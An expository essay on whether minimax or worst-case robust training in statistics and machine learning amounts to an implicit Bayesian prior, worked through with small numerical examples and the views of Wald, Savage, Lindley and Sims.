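# Whether worst-case training amounts to a disguised choice of prior

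## Worst-case rules and the prior that reproduces them

Worst-case training, which engineers also call robust training, fits a model to data so that its largest expected loss over a stated set of distributions, groups or environments is as small as possible. Engineers use it when good average performance can hide serious failures, as when a diagnostic model does well on most patients but badly on the few who had an unusual combination of tests. The mathematics comes from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald began to develop before the Second World War and set out in full in 1950.

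A theorem shows that, in many problems, the rule with the best worst case also has the best average under one particular set of probabilities for the possible cases. Someone who trains for the worst case without saying how likely each case is can therefore end up with exactly the model that a colleague would get by assigning definite probabilities and optimizing the average. Some conclude that worst-case training is a choice of probabilities under another name. Others reply that these probabilities are only a by-product of the calculation and that nobody believes them.

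### States, losses and two ways to rank rules

A regulator who must approve or reject a drug based on a trial faces a decision problem. The *state* is the relevant fact she does not know, here the drug's true effect. Her *actions* are approval and rejection, and the *loss* is a number for how bad each action would be in each state. Each state also determines how probable each trial result is. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) defines the general decision problem using only these parts. A *decision rule* then assigns an action, or a lottery over actions, to every possible trial result.

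The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its expected loss when that state is the actual one. A rule has a separate risk for each state, which makes rules hard to compare. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Three estimators each move the observed frequency of heads four fifths of the way toward a fixed guess of 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Each does very well when the true bias is near its guess and poorly when it is far away. None of the three is plainly a mistake, because no other estimator does at least as well at every bias and better at some. To choose among them, the statistician has to turn each estimator's list of risks into a single score.

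She can average the risks over a *prior*, a probability distribution over the states that she fixes before she sees the data. The rule that minimizes this average is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior. Or she can look only at the largest risk on the list. The rule that makes this risk as small as possible is the *minimax* rule. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated the two as rival solutions to the same problem.

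Teachers of statistics usually present the choice between Bayes-optimal and minimax rules as a trade-off. Balakrishnan (2019) tells his students in *Lecture 17* that Bayes-optimal rules are often easy to compute but somewhat subjective, since they depend on the prior. He describes minimax rules as harder to find and sometimes pessimistic, but not subjective. The theorem below makes that last claim contentious.

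### What worst-case training optimizes

In machine learning the rule is a model, and the unknown state is usually the kind of data the model will meet once it is in use. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the training set. If the examples fall into groups, this amounts to weighting each group's expected loss by the group's share of the data:

average loss = (share of group 1) × (risk in group 1) + (share of group 2) × (risk in group 2) + …

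These shares act as a prior. A group that supplies 1 percent of the examples gets 1 percent of the weight in training.

Worst-case training replaces the sum with a maximum. The trainer chooses an *ambiguity set*, the set of distributions over which to take the worst case, and looks for the model whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the set of all mixtures of the groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture is therefore the one that consists entirely of the worst group, and minimizing the worst-case loss over all mixtures is the same as minimizing the largest group loss.

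One of their datasets shows why someone might want worst-case training. The model must sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The researchers pasted most waterbirds onto water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. A network can therefore score well by relying on the background. After tuning, a network trained to minimize average loss classified 97.0 percent of test images correctly overall, but only 63.7 percent in its worst group. Worst-case training raised accuracy in the worst group to 91.4 percent, while overall accuracy fell to 93.5 percent.

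Sagawa and colleagues had to know the group of every training example to do this, but the model does not receive the group as an input when it is in use. It has to use one function for all the groups, so improving the fit to one group may worsen the fit to another. Without such a conflict, the choice between minimizing the average loss and minimizing the maximum would hardly matter, because a model with the lowest possible loss in every group would minimize both.

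The worst-case objective includes each group's risk but not its share of the training data. If worst-case training involves a prior, that prior must come from something other than those shares.

### Two groups and one number

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a model must predict a numerical label under squared-error loss. Labels in group A have mean 0 and variance 0.1, and those in group B have mean 1 and variance 0.3. The model does not know which group a case belongs to and has no other information, so it must output the same number, q, for every case.

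The expected squared error of a constant guess is the variance of the labels plus the squared distance from the guess to their mean. The two risks are therefore:

risk in group A = 0.1 + q²

risk in group B = 0.3 + (1 − q)²

The 0.1 and the 0.3 are noise that the trainer cannot change. Only the squared terms depend on q. Raising q toward 1 helps group B and hurts group A.

If group B supplies 10 percent of the training data, the average loss is 0.9 times the risk in A plus 0.1 times the risk in B, which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.1)². Average-loss training therefore picks q = 0.1. This choice is good for group A, whose risk is 0.11, but bad for group B, whose risk is 1.11.

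Worst-case training minimizes the larger of the two risks. At small q, B's risk is larger, and it falls as q rises. A's risk rises with q and becomes the larger one after the two are equal. The larger risk is therefore lowest where they are equal, at 0.1 + q² = 0.3 + (1 − q)². The q² terms cancel, leaving 2q = 1.2, so q = 0.6. Both groups then have a risk of 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46.

| Output q | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average loss with 10% B | Larger risk |
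|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Worst-case training more than doubles the average loss, from 0.21 to 0.46, and in exchange cuts the larger risk from 1.11 to 0.46.

The dispute is about the fact that average-loss training can produce the same model as worst-case training. Suppose a different trainer minimizes average loss but gives group B a weight of w instead of 0.1. Her average loss is smallest at the weighted mean of the labels, which is w because the group means are 0 and 1. With w = 0.6, she gets q = 0.6, the same model that her colleague got by worst-case training.

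### The theorem

This follows from a general result about least favorable priors. A prior is *least favorable* if a statistician who knew it was correct, and used the Bayes-optimal rule for it, would still have a higher average risk than under any other prior. Hoff takes the result from a standard textbook by Lehmann and Casella and states it roughly as follows.

*Suppose that a rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior, and that its largest risk equals its average risk under that prior. Then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favorable.*

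The proof relies mainly on the fact that an average never exceeds a maximum. Let d be the rule, p the prior, and e any competing rule.

1. The largest risk of e is at least the average risk of e under p, because a maximum is never below an average.
2. The average risk of e under p is at least the average risk of d under p, because d is Bayes-optimal for p.
3. The average risk of d under p equals the largest risk of d, by assumption.

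So the largest risk of e is at least that of d. No rule has a better worst case than d, which means d is minimax.

To show that p is least favorable, let p′ be any other prior. The Bayes-optimal rule for p′ minimizes average risk under p′, so its average risk there is no greater than that of d. The average risk of d under p′ is no greater than the largest risk of d, which equals the average risk of d under p. So no prior gives its own Bayes-optimal rule a higher average risk than p does.

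The theorem assumes that the rule's largest risk equals its average risk under the prior. This can hold only if the prior puts all its weight on states where the risk is at its maximum. If the prior puts weight on both groups in the example, the two groups must therefore have the same risk, and at q = 0.6 they do. Since 0.6 is also the best output when group B has a weight of 0.6, the theorem applies, and the prior that gives B a probability of 0.6 is least favorable.

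Equal risks alone do not make a rule worst-case optimal. A model that randomly outputs 0.5 half the time and 0.7 the other half has a risk of 0.47 in both groups, but always outputting 0.6 would give each group a lower risk. The proof therefore also requires the rule to be Bayes-optimal for some prior, which excludes rules like this one.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version for worst-case training itself. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and the ambiguity set and the family of models are convex and compact, then the worst-case model also minimizes the ordinary expected loss under some single distribution in the ambiguity set. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, point out that under such conditions a trainer could get the same result by remixing the dataset in the right proportions and then training on the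 average. However, finding those proportions generally requires solving the worst-case problem first. Some worst-case rules also match no prior, and the theorem's conclusion may not hold for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

### The game against Nature

The usual explanation of where a least favorable prior comes from, if nobody supplies it, treats the problem as a game between two players. The statistician chooses a rule, and an opponent, by convention called Nature, chooses the state or, more generally, a probability distribution over states. The game is zero-sum because the statistician's expected loss is Nature's gain. Nature is only a device for keeping track of the maximum, and using it doesn't assume that the world is hostile.

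Wald devoted a section of his 1950 book to this reading, but the least favorable distribution goes back to his first paper on decision theory, according to MacTutor, an archive of the history of mathematics. MacTutor also mentions some disagreement over how much that early work owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper, a founding work of game theory.

*Minimax Procedures* (Kempthorne, 2016) analyzes both orders of play between the statistician and Nature. If the statistician must commit first, Nature sees her rule and puts all the weight on states where it does worst. Knowing this, she picks the minimax rule, which has the smallest maximum risk. If Nature must commit first, the statistician sees the prior and answers with the Bayes-optimal rule. Foreseeing that, Nature picks the least favorable prior, which makes the risk of the statistician's best answer as large as possible. Moving second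 can never hurt, so the statistician's risk is at least as high when she commits first as when Nature does. By von Neumann's theorem, the two risks are equal when there are finitely many states and rules and the players may randomize. If the statistician can't randomize over rules, the two risks can differ.

In the two-group example the whole game fits into one formula. If Nature puts weight w on group B and the trainer outputs q, the trainer's expected loss is

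0.1 + 0.2w + w(1 − w) + (q − w)².

The first two terms are the average noise in the labels, which grows as weight moves to the noisier group. The third measures how far apart the best guesses for the two groups are, and it is greatest when the groups have equal weight. Only the last term depends on q, and the trainer can make it zero by setting q equal to w.

If Nature commits first, the trainer sets q = w and her expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2w + w(1 − w). That is 0.21 at w = 0.1, 0.45 at w = 0.5 and 0.37 at w = 0.9. Nature does best at w = 0.6, where the loss peaks at 0.46. If the trainer commits first, she picks q = 0.6, as the table showed, and her expected loss is 0.46 whatever Nature does. Randomizing would not help her, because under squared error a fixed output always does at least as well as a random one with the same mean.

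The output q = 0.6 and the weight w = 0.6 form a *saddle point*, meaning that the rule and the prior are each a best response to the other. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) writes this condition as a double inequality, which means that changing the prior cannot raise the loss and changing the rule cannot lower it. When q is 0.6, the loss is 0.46 for every w, so changing the prior has no effect. When w is 0.6, the loss is 0.46 + (q − 0.6)², so any other output raises it.

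Some training software explicitly adjusts a prior over groups while it fits the model. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues stores a weight for each group alongside the model's parameters. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model more strongly on examples from heavily weighted groups. With the two groups above, such a procedure would shift weight toward B when q was below 0.6 and toward A when q was above 0.6, and would settle at 0.6. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the model's successive parameters approaches the best worst-case loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. In this kind of training, the stored weights can therefore approximate the least favorable prior.

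### What the 0.6 measures

Nothing in the derivation of 0.6 used the fact that 10 percent of the cases come from group B. The share could have been 1 percent or 50 percent, and the answer would have been the same. Solving for the meeting point with the two variances left as symbols gives

weight on B = 1/2 + (variance in B − variance in A)/2,

which is 0.5 + 0.1. The half comes from the symmetry of the problem, with one guess caught between two means. The extra tenth comes entirely from the noise. B's labels scatter more, so B's risk is higher at any given distance from its mean, and worst-case training moves q toward B to compensate. This does nothing to reduce the scatter itself.

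Słowik and Bottou point out that a group whose data come from bad cameras will have a high loss whatever the model does, and that worst-case training can end up serving that group alone, with slightly better results there and much worse results everywhere else. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in medicine in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. Patients with uninformative tests have high losses that no training can lower, and a worst-case method may give them extra weight merely because they are hard to predict.

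The standard remedy is to score models by *regret*, the loss in excess of what the best choice for the actual state would have incurred. Konti and her co-authors, who call it excess loss, trace the idea to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Under average-loss training with fixed weights, switching to regret doesn't change which model is chosen, because it subtracts the same constant from every model's score. Under worst-case training it can reverse the choice. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show this in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* with two distributions and two candidate guesses. The first distribution always yields 0.1. The second is very noisy, yielding 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The guess of 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while the guess of 0.6 has risks of 0.25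 and 0.26. Minimizing the largest risk selects 0.6. But compared with 0.3, its risk is 0.21 higher on the first distribution and only 0.03 lower on the second, and minimizing the largest regret selects 0.3.

In the two-group example, the same change of score would move the least favorable weight from 0.6 to 0.5. Anyone who calls the weight a belief has to explain why it would change with no new information about group B.

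Yet the weight is derived with the same mathematics used for beliefs. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) remark that minimax criteria can be regarded as "fully prior-free", since they place no restriction on the distribution over states. They later use the argument from the game to show that a minimax rule is Bayes-optimal against its least favorable prior. Both statements are correct, because the trainer can choose her rule without specifying a prior and the rule can still be optimal under a particular one.

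Philosophers and economists call a prior of this kind an *as-if prior*, meaning one that reproduces an agent's choices whether or not the agent believes it. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who saw only the output 0.6, and assumed that the trainer had minimized average loss, would infer that the trainer took 60 percent of cases to come from group B. The trainer has the records and knows that the figure is 10 percent. The model has no records, only the output that training gave it. Whether the trainer or the model holds 0.6 as a credence is a separate question from whether 0.6 is an as-if prior.

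## The case that a worst-case rule is a prior in disguise

A trainer who reaches the output 0.6 by minimizing the larger risk has the same model as a Bayesian who gave group B a probability of 0.6. Strict Bayesians think she must justify that probability even if she declines to state one, because they hold that a reasonable person's uncertainty always takes the form of probabilities.

Bayesians began to examine Wald's theory in this light soon after he published it. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), which first appeared in 1952, summarized and generalized the theory and discussed how it relates to rational behavior.

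### Four premises and three conclusions

The Bayesian argument can be set out in four premises.

1. The worst-case rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior.
2. A reasonable person's choices fit together as if she had averaged losses using a single set of probabilities.
3. Someone whose choice would be reasonable only under certain probabilities must be ready to defend those probabilities.
4. A person's credences are whatever probabilities reproduce her choices.

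The first premise alone supports a claim of *coincidence*, that some Bayesian would also choose the worst-case rule. Adding the next two supports a claim of *accountability*, that whoever uses the rule must answer for the plausibility of the matching prior. A claim of *belief*, that whoever uses the rule believes the prior, also requires the last premise.

Where the theorem applies, both sides accept as a mathematical fact that a worst-case rule is also Bayes-optimal for some prior. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, credits Wald with the general result. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Wald proved that the admissible rules are essentially the Bayes-optimal ones, and Lindley finds it remarkable that a resolutely anti-Bayesian school of statistics grew out of Wald's work.

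The economist Christopher Sims is the clearest advocate of the accountability claim. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he warned that people who make decisions by a sensible-looking procedure may never notice that it implies prior beliefs they would firmly reject if someone spelled them out. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage works out what probabilities a user of one minimax rule would need. Neither claims that the user believes the prior. Sims's warning even presupposes that she may not, since people don't ordinarily reject what they believe when they hear it stated.

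### Why choices should fit a single set of probabilities

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Lindley (2000) describes several arguments for that premise in *The Philosophy of Statistics*. One compares an uncertain event with drawing a red ball from an urn. If you find the event just as uncertain as the draw, the proportion of red balls measures your uncertainty, and proportions combine by the rules of probability. Another argument is that someone whose betting odds break those rules is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets on which she loses money whatever happens. Lindley concludes that these arguments rule out methods that combine uncertainties by taking maxima and minima.

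He assumes only that people would want to state their probabilities if they knew how, not that they already can. He points out that someone who cannot measure the distance to the moon may still believe that the distance exists. On this view, a trainer who has never written down a prior is like someone who hasn't yet taken a measurement.

Savage derives probabilities from preferences. He requires, among other things, that a person rank all the available acts in a single order and obey the *sure-thing principle*. This principle says that if two acts have the same consequences in some states, her preference between them should depend only on the other states. Savage argues that anyone who accepts both requirements is committed to having personal probabilities.

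A minimax chooser breaks one requirement or the other, depending on how she scores acts. Suppose she uses plain loss. Act A has a loss of 3 in the first state and 0 in the second, act B has a loss of 2 in both, and both acts have a loss of 0 in a third state. She prefers B because its largest loss is 2, while A's is 3. Now suppose both acts have a loss of 3 in the third state. Their largest losses are then equal, so she no longer prefers B. This violates the sure-thing principle, because nothing has changed in the states where the acts differ.

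Savage's own version of minimax scores each act by regret, which measures it against the best act available. A new option can therefore reverse someone's choice between two old ones even if she doesn't take the new one. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares the reversal to a customer switching from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher has geese.

Berger (1985) begins *Minimax Analysis*, a chapter of a standard textbook, by conceding that minimax "is not consistent with" the axioms that justify Bayesian analysis. This leaves him, he adds, in the uncomfortable position of having to ask why the chapter is of any interest, and many Bayesians would deny that it is. He then discusses when minimax can be useful anyway.

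### What incoherence can cost

Lindley argues that violating the axiom has consequences. In his example, a scientist who finds the minimax rule separately for each of two experiments on the same question may end up with a pair of rules that is worse than another pair in every state.

For example, a doctor might have one of two test kits. The first gives a positive result for half of sick patients and for no healthy ones. The second gives an all-clear for half of healthy patients and for no sick ones. Treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one each count as a loss of 1.

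With the first kit, the minimax doctor treats every patient who tests positive and a random third of the rest. A healthy patient then has a 1/3 chance of needless treatment. A sick patient goes untreated with probability 1/2 × 2/3, which is also 1/3. With the second kit, she withholds treatment from everyone with an all-clear and from a random third of the rest, and both risks are again 1/3.

Suppose a coin toss decides which kit the supplier sends. Her risk is 1/3 whether the patient is sick or healthy. She could instead treat only patients who test positive when she gets the first kit, and everyone without an all-clear when she gets the second. The first kit would then give a risk of 0 for a healthy patient and 1/2 for a sick one, and the second would give 1/2 for a healthy patient and 0 for a sick one. Averaged over the coin toss, her risk would fall to 1/4 whether the patient is sick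 or healthy.

The minimax doctor did worse because no single prior makes both of her lotteries optimal. Her lottery with the first kit is Bayes-optimal only if the patient is sick with probability 2/3, and her lottery with the second kit only if that probability is 1/3. A colleague who used a prior of 1/2 for both kits would have found the better plan.

A minimax doctor who had worked out one plan for both kits before the coin toss would do the same. The objection therefore applies to people who compute a new worst case for each problem. Sims likewise limits his version to minimax behavior "applied de novo to each of a sequence of choice sets", which can fail to match any single prior and can expose the person to a Dutch book.

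If the doctor's choices as a whole fit no prior, then by the Bayesians' own standard she has no prior, hidden or otherwise, that explains them all, which complicates the idea that her rule is a prior in disguise. Each choice alone still matches a prior. So a critic who calls her incoherent can say that she acts as if the probability of sickness were 2/3 today and 1/3 tomorrow, but can hardly add that she believes one of these numbers throughout.

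### Priors that a user would have to defend

The accountability claim is most persuasive where the matching prior is plainly unreasonable. Savage discusses an example by the statisticians J. L. Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person sees a coin of unknown bias land some number of times, names a probability for heads on the next toss, and pays a fine equal to the squared error. Her expected fine is

(stated probability − bias)² + bias × (1 − bias).

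If she always states 1/2, her expected fine is 1/4 for every bias. If the coin is fair, no answer has an expected fine below 1/4, because the second term alone is that large. Always stating 1/2 is therefore minimax, and she would keep stating it even after a thousand heads in a row.

This behavior is Bayes-optimal under only one prior, complete certainty that the coin is fair. Under any other prior, she would either change her answer in response to the tosses or keep it fixed at a number other than 1/2. Savage calls it absurd to ignore the tosses. Few people would defend such certainty about a coin of unknown bias, and someone who wouldn't has good reason to drop the rule.

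Savage's remedy is to switch to regret. This removes the second term of the fine, which no answer can affect, and the minimax rule then uses the data sensibly. After n tosses, it moves the observed frequency of heads toward 1/2 by a fraction 1/(1 + √n) of the distance, which is about 0.3 percent for 100,000 tosses.

Even this milder rule has a price, and Savage puts a number on it. After 100,000 tosses, its expected squared error is the same for every bias. Taking that error as 1, the plain observed frequency has an error of about 1.006 if the coin is fair, and 0.966 if the bias is 0.4 or 0.6. For biases further from 1/2 the plain frequency does better still. So someone who chooses the minimax estimate gains at most about 0.006 when the bias lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and gives up at least 0.034 when it lies outside. The choice can pay on average only if the inner range has a probability of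 at least

0.034 / (0.034 + 0.006), or about 0.84 before rounding the inputs.

Someone less confident than this that the coin is nearly fair should use the plain frequency. Savage grants that a person might be that confident in special circumstances. He uses the figure to explain why most people would be dissatisfied with the minimax estimate, which suits someone with a different opinion about the coin from theirs.

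### Savage's reasons for sometimes using the rule anyway

Savage rejected any blanket defense of minimax. Writing in 1954, he imagined an offer to bet five dollars, at even money, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Someone minimizing her largest regret would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, but Savage thought betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment.

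But Savage also described when he would follow the minimax rule himself. Suppose the minimax act guarantees a small regret, and a friend urges an alternative on him, perhaps on a tip from a broker. Savage can answer that he knows the most he can lose with his own choice, and that he might lose many times as much with the friend's. The friend then reminds him that he believes in personal probability, and that by his own probabilities the alternative has an expected regret several times smaller. Savage still might not switch, because judgments of probability, he writes, often have "an aura of vagueness". He may not know his own mind well enough to act on them, whereas he is quite sure of the guarantee.

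This counts against the belief claim. Savage, who did more than almost anyone to base probability on preference, says that his probabilities favor one act but that he chooses the minimax act anyway. An observer who inferred the matching prior from that choice would get Savage's beliefs wrong. Savage doesn't reject accountability, since he answers the friend, but he answers by discussing how far he trusts his own probabilities and how little is at stake, and never defends the matching prior.

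Savage also tentatively suggested a Bayesian use for the worst-case rule that does not require anyone to hold the matching prior. A group of people who share values but disagree about probabilities must choose an act together. For each act, every member works out how much she expects to lose compared with the act she thinks best, and the group picks the act for which the largest of these figures is smallest. He called the procedure "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it.

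He was less patient in a new preface he wrote in 1971. He listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of non-Bayesian statistics, which could succeed only by accident and approximately. He now thought that a careful study of admissibility leads almost inexorably to personal probabilities.

### Sims on robust monetary policy

Sims was writing about economists who had begun to apply worst-case methods to central banking. A central bank sets interest rates using a model of the economy that it doesn't fully trust. In robust control, the bank chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable of a range of models close to its own. Some economists read this as acting on a deliberately distorted belief.

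Sims regards worst-case methods as convenient approximations to the full Bayesian procedure, in which one assesses a prior, looks at the evidence and minimizes expected loss. He thinks approximations are useful because people do the full procedure badly. Even careful Bayesians tend to pick priors of a conventional shape and overlook how different uncertainties might interact. A worst-case calculation produces a prior automatically, as do the formulas statisticians use to generate standard reference priors. The decision-maker can then inspect the prior, and should discard it if it makes no sense. She learns something if the prior seems, on reflection, close to what she might believe but leads to a very different policy from the one she had in mind.

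Sims argues that the acceptable reliance on an approximation depends on who is deciding. A person buying a washing machine may reasonably take a shortcut that a central bank should not. Sims therefore objects when economists assume that the public plans for the worst case and then recommend that policymakers do the same.

Sims examines what the worst-case calculations in three papers from 1999 and 2000 allow to vary, rather than calculating the prior implied by any particular policy. He finds that the calculations concentrate on minor questions. The economists treat the coefficients of their models as uncertain, but Sims thinks two other questions are likely to matter much more: whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and whether prices could fall in a spiral that the bank cannot stop. One of the models rules out any long-run trade-off between inflation and output.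 All three leave out the fact that interest rates cannot fall far below zero, which makes a deflationary spiral dangerous.

On these major questions, the calculations rest on what Sims calls dogmatic assumptions. Reweighting the models within the range could not correct this, because a least favorable prior gives zero probability to everything outside the ambiguity set. So he mainly fears that the implied prior will look harmless. The resulting policy stays close to that of the original model, and the word "robust" then reassures people about dangers that nobody examined.

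The same holds for worst-case training over groups. A trainer who takes the worst case over four kinds of bird photograph assumes nothing about how common each kind is, but she still assumes that there is no fifth kind. Although a calculation produced the weights on the four kinds, she chose the kinds herself and can clearly be held accountable for that choice.

Defenders of worst-case methods sometimes reply that explicit probabilities over models are too hard to compute with. Sims doubts this. He cites the economist Glenn Rudebusch, who in 1998 used probabilities to evaluate several kinds of model uncertainty, with models at least as large as those in the robust-control papers.

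### A worst-case choice that no prior explains

The first premise can fail in a very small problem. A walker at a fork doesn't know whether the left or the right path leads home. Her loss is 0 if she takes the correct path and 1 if she takes the wrong one. She can also wait for help, with a loss of 0.6 whichever path is correct.

| Choice | Cost if home is left | Cost if home is right | Largest cost |
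|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Toss a fair coin for left or right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If she is not allowed to use the coin, waiting has the smallest worst-case loss, but no prior makes it the best choice. Let p be the probability that home is to the left. Going left has an expected loss of 1 − p, and going right has an expected loss of p. The smaller of these is never more than 0.5, so a Bayesian would always take one of the paths.

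In the game against Nature, the order of play matters. The walker can guarantee a loss of at most 0.6 if she commits first, but Nature can force a loss of only 0.5 if it commits first. Because these values differ, there is no saddle point, and the theorem from the previous section does not apply.

Tossing a coin to choose between left and right has an expected loss of 0.5 wherever home is. This beats waiting in both states, so waiting is no longer minimax. Unlike waiting, the coin toss is optimal under a prior. If p is 1/2, going left, going right and tossing the coin all have an expected loss of 0.5, and no option has a lower one.

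The general condition is easier to see on a graph that plots each rule as a point, with its risk in one state on the horizontal axis and its risk in the other on the vertical. A prior corresponds to a family of parallel lines, each joining points with the same average risk. The Bayes-optimal rule is the first point a line touches as it slides outward from the corner where both risks are zero. Going left is at (0, 1), going right is at (1, 0), and waiting is at (0.6, 0.6), which is farther out than the segment joining left and right. A line of any slope therefore reaches left or right before it reaches waiting. Randomizing between left and right adds every point on the segment, including the coin toss.

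The collection of rules is *convex* if, for any two rules, some available rule does at least as well, in every state, as a lottery between them. Allowing lotteries guarantees this. Some losses, such as squared error, guarantee it without lotteries, which is why the two-group example needed no coin. If the loss from waiting were only 0.4, waiting would also match a prior without a coin, and any p from 0.4 to 0.6 would do.

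*Compactness* means, roughly, that the sets of rules and priors include their limits, so a best rule and a worst prior exist. Without it, the match between a worst-case rule and a prior may hold only in the limit. For example, a statistician might estimate an unknown quantity, which could be any real number, from one measurement with normally distributed noise of variance 1. Reporting the measurement itself gives an expected squared error of 1 whatever the quantity is. Against a normal prior of variance v, the lowest possible average error is v/(v + 1), which is 0.9 for v = 9 and 0.99 for v = 99. Every rule's worst-case error is at least as large as each of these averages, and they approach 1 as v grows, so reporting the measurement is minimax. But no prior gives an average of exactly 1, because it would have to spread its probability evenly over an infinite line, which no probability distribution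 can do.

Where there are finitely many states and actions and the decision-maker can randomize, both conditions hold and every minimax rule has a matching prior.

### The reply that such a rule is worse off

A Bayesian can use the walker's case to support her own view. Waiting is optimal under no prior, and tossing a coin gives a lower expected loss in both states. Where convexity and compactness hold, any rule that is optimal under no prior can be beaten in every state in the same way. The proof uses the game against Nature again, this time scoring each alternative by its expected loss minus that of the rule. Whatever prior Nature commits to, the statistician has an alternative with a score below zero, because the rule is not optimal under that prior. Convexity and compactness ensure that the order of play makes no difference, so she must also have a single alternative whose score is below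 zero in every state.

The mathematics is sound, but the reply requires that the walker can choose a path by tossing a coin and that the location of home does not depend on how the coin lands. A company that must deploy one fixed model, or an official who must give every applicant the same reasons, may not be able to decide at random. Without randomization, each path does no better than waiting in at least one state, so the charge of waste no longer holds.

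The reply also depends on her caring only about average loss. Tossing the coin has an average loss of 0.5, but on the day the loss is either 0 or 1, while waiting has a certain loss of 0.6. Savage would answer that these numbers should already measure everything that matters to her, including any dislike of risk, so she has no further reason to mind the spread. This is the standard assumption of expected-utility theory, but someone who uses worst-case methods to limit actual damage may well not share it.

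Even where the lottery is available, the matching prior may explain less than it seems to. In the two-group example, the only best response to a weight of 0.6 on group B is the output 0.6, so the prior alone would lead a Bayesian to choose it. The walker's prior of 1/2 does not single out the coin toss. As Savage notes, no mixture of acts can have a better average than every act in it, so a Bayesian never needs to randomize. With p at 1/2, the walker would do just as well on average by going left without a toss, though she would lose 1 if she were wrong. Only her concern for the worst case gives her a reason to prefer the toss.

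## The case that the prior is only a by-product of the problem

If umbrellas become cheaper, someone who thinks it will probably rain may decide to buy one, but she has no reason to change her mind about the rain, because she has learned nothing about the weather. A belief about the world should change only when the believer learns something about the world.

The least favorable prior, by contrast, changes with the loss, the available actions and the amount of data the statistician plans to collect, even when none of these is evidence about the state. Defenders of worst-case methods can therefore argue that the prior describes the decision problem and not anyone's opinion. They can accept the theorem in full and still reject the belief claim, that whoever uses a worst-case rule believes the matching prior.

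### What Wald wanted priors for

Wald discussed Bayes-optimal rules mainly because he needed them for his proofs, and he did not think he was uncovering anyone's opinions. He wrote that in many statistical problems one cannot assume that a prior distribution exists, and that where one does exist the experimenter usually doesn't know it. He thought the minimax rule was generally reasonable in either case, when the experimenter has no prior to act on.

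He was also careful about the game against Nature. He wrote that we "can hardly say" that Nature wishes to maximize the risk, though he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter to behave as if it did. Readers who rejected that attitude would still need the game for its theorems. *Least-favourable distribution*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes statistical practice similarly. Practitioners look for a decision that protects them against the largest loss, and they do not usually use the least favorable distribution as a guide.

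These remarks show what users of the method intend, but a Bayesian need not accept that they settle the question. Wald wrote of priors as facts that an experimenter might not know, such as the proportion of good lots a factory produces. Savage's personal probabilities are different, and a person can have them without having written them down. The argument based on what makes the prior change is stronger because it doesn't rely on what people say about their own beliefs.

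### Changing only the loss

In the two-group example, scoring the model by regret moves the least favorable weight on group B from 0.6 to 0.5. Someone who believed group B had a probability of 0.6 would output 0.6 under both scores. The worst-case trainer outputs 0.6 under the original score and 0.5 under regret, so no single prior reproduces both choices.

Wald's practical advice on inspecting goods gives another example. An inspector must accept or reject a lot after testing a sample of fixed size. The true cost of accepting a bad lot rises with the share of defective items, but Wald says that a simpler loss will often do, with 1 for a wrong decision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inspector counts it as wrong to reject a lot with at most 3 percent defective items or to accept one with more than 7 percent, and counts either decision as acceptable in between. A sample is most likely to mislead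 her about lots at the edges of that range, so the least favorable prior puts all its weight on two defect rates, 3 percent and just over 7 percent. If she changes the cut-offs to 4 and 6 percent, the prior moves with them. She chose the cut-offs to simplify her arithmetic, and she never thought they were the only defect rates the factory could produce.

Economists have studied a more elaborate example for medical and social programs. A planner must decide what fraction of a population should receive a new treatment. The treatment's average effect compared with the status quo is unknown and may be negative. A trial gives her one normally distributed estimate of that effect, with a standard error of 1. Her regret is the size of the effect times the fraction of people she assigned wrongly. To minimize her largest average regret, she should treat everyone when the estimate is positive and nobody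 when it is negative.

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, object that this rule is too sensitive to luck in the sample. After 100 successes and 99 failures it treats the whole population, but if one success had been a failure it would treat no one. They propose averaging the square of the regret instead, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The minimax rule then becomes gradual. For an estimate Y, the planner treats the fraction

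exp(2.46 Y) / (1 + exp(2.46 Y)).

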